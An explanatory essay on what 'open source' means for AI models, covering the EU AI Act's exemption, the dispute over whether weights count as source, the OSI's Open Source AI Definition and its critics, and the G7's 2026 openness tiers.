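In the EU, a model's license can change its developer's legal duties. While legislators were drafting the AI Act, several organizations lobbied to exempt open-source AI. LAION, a nonprofit that builds public datasets, argued in an open letter that open models make AI safer because outsiders can inspect them. Google warned of "a chilling effect on open collaboration in the AI ecosystem", and the head of Microsoft's GitHub also wanted open source exempted.

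Widder and colleagues noticed that many of the most outspoken participants in the debate came from the companies that open AI was supposed to challenge. They also found LAION's argument puzzling, because outsiders need documentation and test results to inspect a model, and the draft law would have required developers to produce much of that.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains a limited exemption. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties if the license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Every developer must still have a copyright policy and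 publish a summary of the training data.

The argument about licenses has little effect on these duties for the largest models, because the exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so it would be ineligible even under the MIT License.

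Whether a license qualifies as open source matters more for smaller models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial license for particular uses. The 700-million-user threshold alone therefore disqualifies Llama's community license.

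The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about license terms that restrict harmful uses. Its guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A license whose only unusual term was a narrow ban on weapons development might therefore count as open source under the AI Act but fail the OSD.

Of Meta's 2026 releases, Muse Glimmer has an Apache license that should qualify under these rules if no separate policy restricts its use. Muse Spark Open's revenue limit probably rules it out, and it may well be large enough to exceed the systemic-risk threshold anyway. The Act allows the Commission to start fining developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The meaning of openness may still change, since OpenUK reports that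 the G7 governments were examining it in 2026.

Small companies don't necessarily benefit from the exemption. Widder and colleagues cite the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that it could shift compliance work from a model's large developer to the small firm that adapts it. The final Act leaves some of that problem in place. A Berlin startup that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model will have to document its own product once the rules for high-risk systems apply, but the exemption means the model's developer doesn't have to give the startup the technical information it needs.

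## Does the term fit model weights?

Criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. Everyone agrees which files are the source code for Redis, but for Llama some people point to the weights and others to the data and code that Meta used to produce them. If the weights are not source code, "source-available" is the wrong term for Llama, whatever its license permits.

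### Weights as compiled code

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. He adds that models like Llama are open source in name only. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, also regards the data as the source, according to The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). On this view, training works like a compiler that turns data and training code into weights.

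A participant in an OSI forum thread, *Proposal to Handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI Definition*, suggested a thought experiment. If every compiled copy of the database PostgreSQL disappeared, anyone with the source code could compile it again at once. If every copy of Llama's weights disappeared, nobody outside Meta could rebuild them. Meta could train another Llama, though it would probably be slightly different, since even a model's creators find training hard to repeat exactly.

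The term also fits weights poorly because people can't read them as they read source code. A programmer can open the Redis code and find the lines that decide when a stored item expires. Nobody can read Llama's weights that way, so researchers who want to know how a model stores a fact have to run experiments on it. OpenForum Europe argues in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that access to a model isn't enough because a model, unlike source code, is not inherently understandable to a human.

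### Weights as the form people modify

Criterion 2 is about modifying a program, though, and most people who modify a model start from its weights. For example, a hospital that wants Llama to write discharge letters in its house style can collect a few thousand old letters and fine-tune the model, which means running a short extra round of training that adjusts the existing weights. Meta's training data would not help, because the hospital would have to train a new Llama on it at great expense and then still fine-tune that model on the letters.

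The comparison with compiled code is weak here, because a programmer with only the compiled version of Redis can hardly change what it does. The Open Source Initiative also rejects equating training data with source code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts a model with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, can read and can reliably rebuild. It adds that practitioners don't necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model.

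Some changes to a model would require its training data. If a bank learned that the data included leaked records of its customers, fine-tuning might teach the model not to repeat them, but nobody could be sure the model no longer contained them. The reliable remedy would be to delete the records from the data and train again. A developer planning the next version of a model will often change the data too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes roughly this complaint in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. He grants that people can run an open-weight model and train it further, but objects that they can't fully customize it or see how it works.

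Cost explains much of the disagreement. Compiling Redis costs very little, so programmers edit the source and rebuild rather than patch the compiled program. If training a large model cost ten dollars, many more people would want the training data. People read software source code, edit it and build the program from it. Weights are useful only for editing, and only for some edits, so calling them source stretches the word's meaning considerably.

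Distillation makes the source of a model even harder to identify. Hugging Face describes Muse Glimmer as distilled from Muse, which means that Meta trained Glimmer to imitate the larger model. Rebuilding Glimmer from scratch would require Muse, or at least a record of its outputs, and Muse had its own training data.

### What follows for "source-available"

A Llama download contains weights and a small program that runs them. People can read the program's code, so the program is source-available in the literal sense. If weights are not source, the model is not source-available. The closest software category would then be freeware, which people may download and run for free without seeing the source, although freeware is much harder to adapt than weights are.

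Anyone who corrects "open source" to "source-available" therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that weights are source. Meta's claim that Llama is open source depends on the same premise. Schneier and Perens think Meta withheld the source, so they can't consistently use either label for Llama.

If weights count as source, then "source-available", in the narrow sense, fits Llama exactly. But DeepSeek's R1 is then open source, because its MIT License doesn't restrict how the model is used and the missing training data doesn't count against it. Many critics of Llama would not want to accept that conclusion about R1.

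### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on October 28, 2024, after two years of consultation. It defines the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system as the weights, the code and "data information", and requires developers to supply all three.

The weights must be released under OSI-approved terms. The code must be under an OSI-approved license and include everything used to process the data, train the model and run it. The data information must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered. The developer must also list all data available publicly or from third parties,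 even for a fee, and say where to get it.

These requirements apply even to someone who claims to offer only "open source weights". Despite its Apache license, Muse Glimmer is therefore not open source under the OSAID without the training code and data information.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reached this answer partly by vote. In early 2024, volunteers in four groups studied Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. Their votes classed weights and training code as "required", but training datasets only as "maybe required". The OSI admits that it drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" arbitrarily. It then tested whether the line gave sensible results by asking if a definition without mandatory datasets would include Pythia, an EleutherAI model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the US, and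 still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi.

Volunteers then reviewed thirteen systems, but most of the volunteers couldn't finish because they couldn't find the documents they needed. Of the systems they reached a decision on, Pythia, Google's T5, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licenses.

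### Too lax or too strict

FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that critics attacked the definition almost immediately, mainly because it doesn't require open training data. According to FOSS Force, the Free Software Foundation is stricter and will not call a machine-learning application free unless all the training data and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms, though it recognizes that this could cause legitimate conflicts in some situations. Perens called the OSAID "less than Open Source", and later told The New Stack that the OSI should have kept the old definition and published a procedure for applying it to AI.

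Schneier went further and suggested that industry had co-opted the OSI. Two of the eight volunteers who studied Llama 2 worked for Meta, but the model failed the review, so if Meta tried to get it approved, it did not succeed.

In its defense, the OSI says that developers often have no right to share the data they train on. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to have them published. Copyright also differs between countries, and the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Italy, where the state holds a copyright on Michelangelo's *David*. EU law sometimes lets developers train on copyrighted works but doesn't let them redistribute those works. The OSI argues that requiring all the data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche. With data information, someone else can leave out the data that can't be shared and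 train a new model on the rest.

That is a good argument for excusing developers from sharing data they can't share, but not data they would merely prefer to keep. The OSI's documents aren't quite consistent on this point. Its FAQ says developers must share open data, meaning data that anyone may copy and redistribute. The definition requires descriptions and lists, so a developer who assembled a dataset and could lawfully publish it might comply by describing it well.

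Other critics find the definition too demanding. Joomla Community Magazine reports the objection that no major commercial release meets it, and OpenUK concludes that the definition "did not gain support". In 2025 the OSI answered that a system either meets the threshold for open source or doesn't, and that developers were moving toward it. It cited IBM's Granite and DeepSeek's R1, whose makers had released more of their training code, and Common Pile, an open dataset from EleutherAI.

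The OSI had always meant to revise the definition. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) announced a talk on recommendations to the OSI's board for an updated version, and the roadmap in Joomla Community Magazine set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. On October 21, 2026, the OSI gathered invited experts in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's impact and shape how people apply it, according to the invitation, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026). The OSI was still collecting opinions about halfway through the target quarter, on November 10, when the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) called the meeting the first in a series on the definition's future.

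### How many models qualify

The industry analyst firm RedMonk surveyed prominent models in *Open and Closed* (May 2026). About two weeks later, it sorted a slightly larger sample by license in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. Excluding 28 closed models left 40, half of which had OSI-approved licenses. None of the 40 was open source AI, because no developer had released the full training code.

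A few came close to qualifying. IBM documented its training methods in detail, Meta published scripts for fine-tuning Llama, and DeepSeek released some of the code for the later stages of training. RedMonk left Olmo and Pythia out of its sample because they weren't competitive with the other models, so it found only that no leading model qualifies.

The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found much the same. None of sixteen notable open releases came with the "data recipe" that the OSI asks for. This result also depends on the choice of models, since Mozilla's chief technology officer opens the same publication by praising a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The Mozilla Foundation endorsed the OSAID in 2024, but Mozilla uses "open source AI" in the publication's title and, unless stated otherwise, calls any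 model with downloadable weights "open" in the text.

Both counts support the complaint that the OSAID excludes nearly everything people use, but they don't show that the OSI set the threshold in the wrong place. Olmo and the Swiss model show that a developer can release all the parts, and the leading companies have commercial reasons not to.

### Open weights, weights-available, open access

If almost no models qualify as open source AI, people need another name for the ones they download. Schneier, despite objecting to the OSAID, proposed "open weights" for partly open models. The term avoids the dispute over source because it names the part that the developer released, but its implications for the license are less clear.

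The Open Source Initiative's page on "open weights" restricts the term to weights under an OSI-approved license, and credits Meeker with publishing an Open Weights Definition in 2023. But Toscano, writing for the OSI, applies it to any model whose trained parameters are accessible. RedMonk reserved the term for OSI-approved licenses in its 2026 count, then called Llama "open weight" a few months later in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). A reader who sees "open weights" in a headline therefore can't tell whether a company with 800 million users may use the model.

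"Weights-available" is the exact counterpart of "source-available" in the narrow sense. It covers models whose weights people can download under a license that the OSI hasn't approved, and it doesn't imply anything about source. It is the most accurate short label for Llama, but the software term is still in use. In the same article, RedMonk calls the license of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters "source available". "Open access", which Toscano defines as publicly available, is the least informative label because it specifies neither what the license permits nor which parts the developer released.

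All the labels that depend on a license share a weakness, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. RedMonk points out that if it doesn't, licenses based on copyright can't govern them. Meta might still enforce its terms as a contract against a company that accepted them, but it would have a much weaker claim against someone who got the files elsewhere. The OSAID takes no position, and allows that weights "may be free by their nature". In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a license written for models as well as software. By early September the public discussion had passed 90 messages without a decision.

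### The G7's four tiers

On May 29, 2026, the G7 digital ministers approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. They treat openness as a spectrum and judge a model by five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code (the code needed to run the model), training code and training data. They ask anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply.

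They then define four tiers, all for models released free of charge:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data** comes with weights, deployment code, training code and all the training data, under an open-source license.
- **Open Source AI** is the same, except that the developer may replace data that is legally or technically impossible to share with detailed information about it.
- **Open Weights AI** comes with weights and deployment code under an open-source license.
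- **Weights Available AI** comes with weights and deployment code under a license that restricts use, for example by purpose, by place or for commercial users.

The OSI spent three months helping to draft the G7's tiers. According to its announcement (Open Source Initiative, 2026), the tier called Open Source AI broadly follows the OSAID but permits missing data only where sharing is impossible. This closes the gap that critics had found in the OSI's definition. The idea of a spectrum is compatible, if awkwardly, with the threshold the OSI insisted on in 2025, as long as a model has to reach a fixed point on the spectrum before anyone calls it open source.

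RedMonk goes further and concludes that the G7 is in effect replacing "open source AI" with "open weights", because a category with no competitive models hardly matters. It welcomes the change, since vendors could then benefit from the appeal of the word "open" without weakening what "open source" means for software. RedMonk concedes that two of the four tiers still carry the name, and nothing in the ministers' text recommends dropping it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) hasn't given up the term either. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, published in September 2026, uses Olmo to show the benefits of releasing more than the weights. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data, then tracked how the model memorized or forgot it. They relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

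### Two questions about a release

The G7's ladder combines the license and the parts released into one ranking, and some models don't fit it well. BLOOM comes with nearly everything the OSAID requires, but because its license forbids certain uses, it is on the bottom tier with Llama 4, whose developer released far less. Rating the license and the released parts separately avoids this problem.

| Model | Does the license restrict use? | Parts released | G7 tier |
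|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes | Weights, code to run them | Weights Available AI |
| BLOOM | Yes | Weights, training code, data information | Weights Available AI |
| Muse Glimmer | No | Weights, code to run them | Open Weights AI |
| Olmo | No | Weights, training code, training data | Open Source AI or higher |

In the narrow sense, "source-available" describes Llama 4 and BLOOM but not Glimmer or Olmo, assuming that no separate usage policy binds Glimmer's users. The term therefore distinguishes these models only by their licenses. A company with 800 million users could build on either Glimmer or Olmo without asking permission, but a researcher could search only Olmo's training data.
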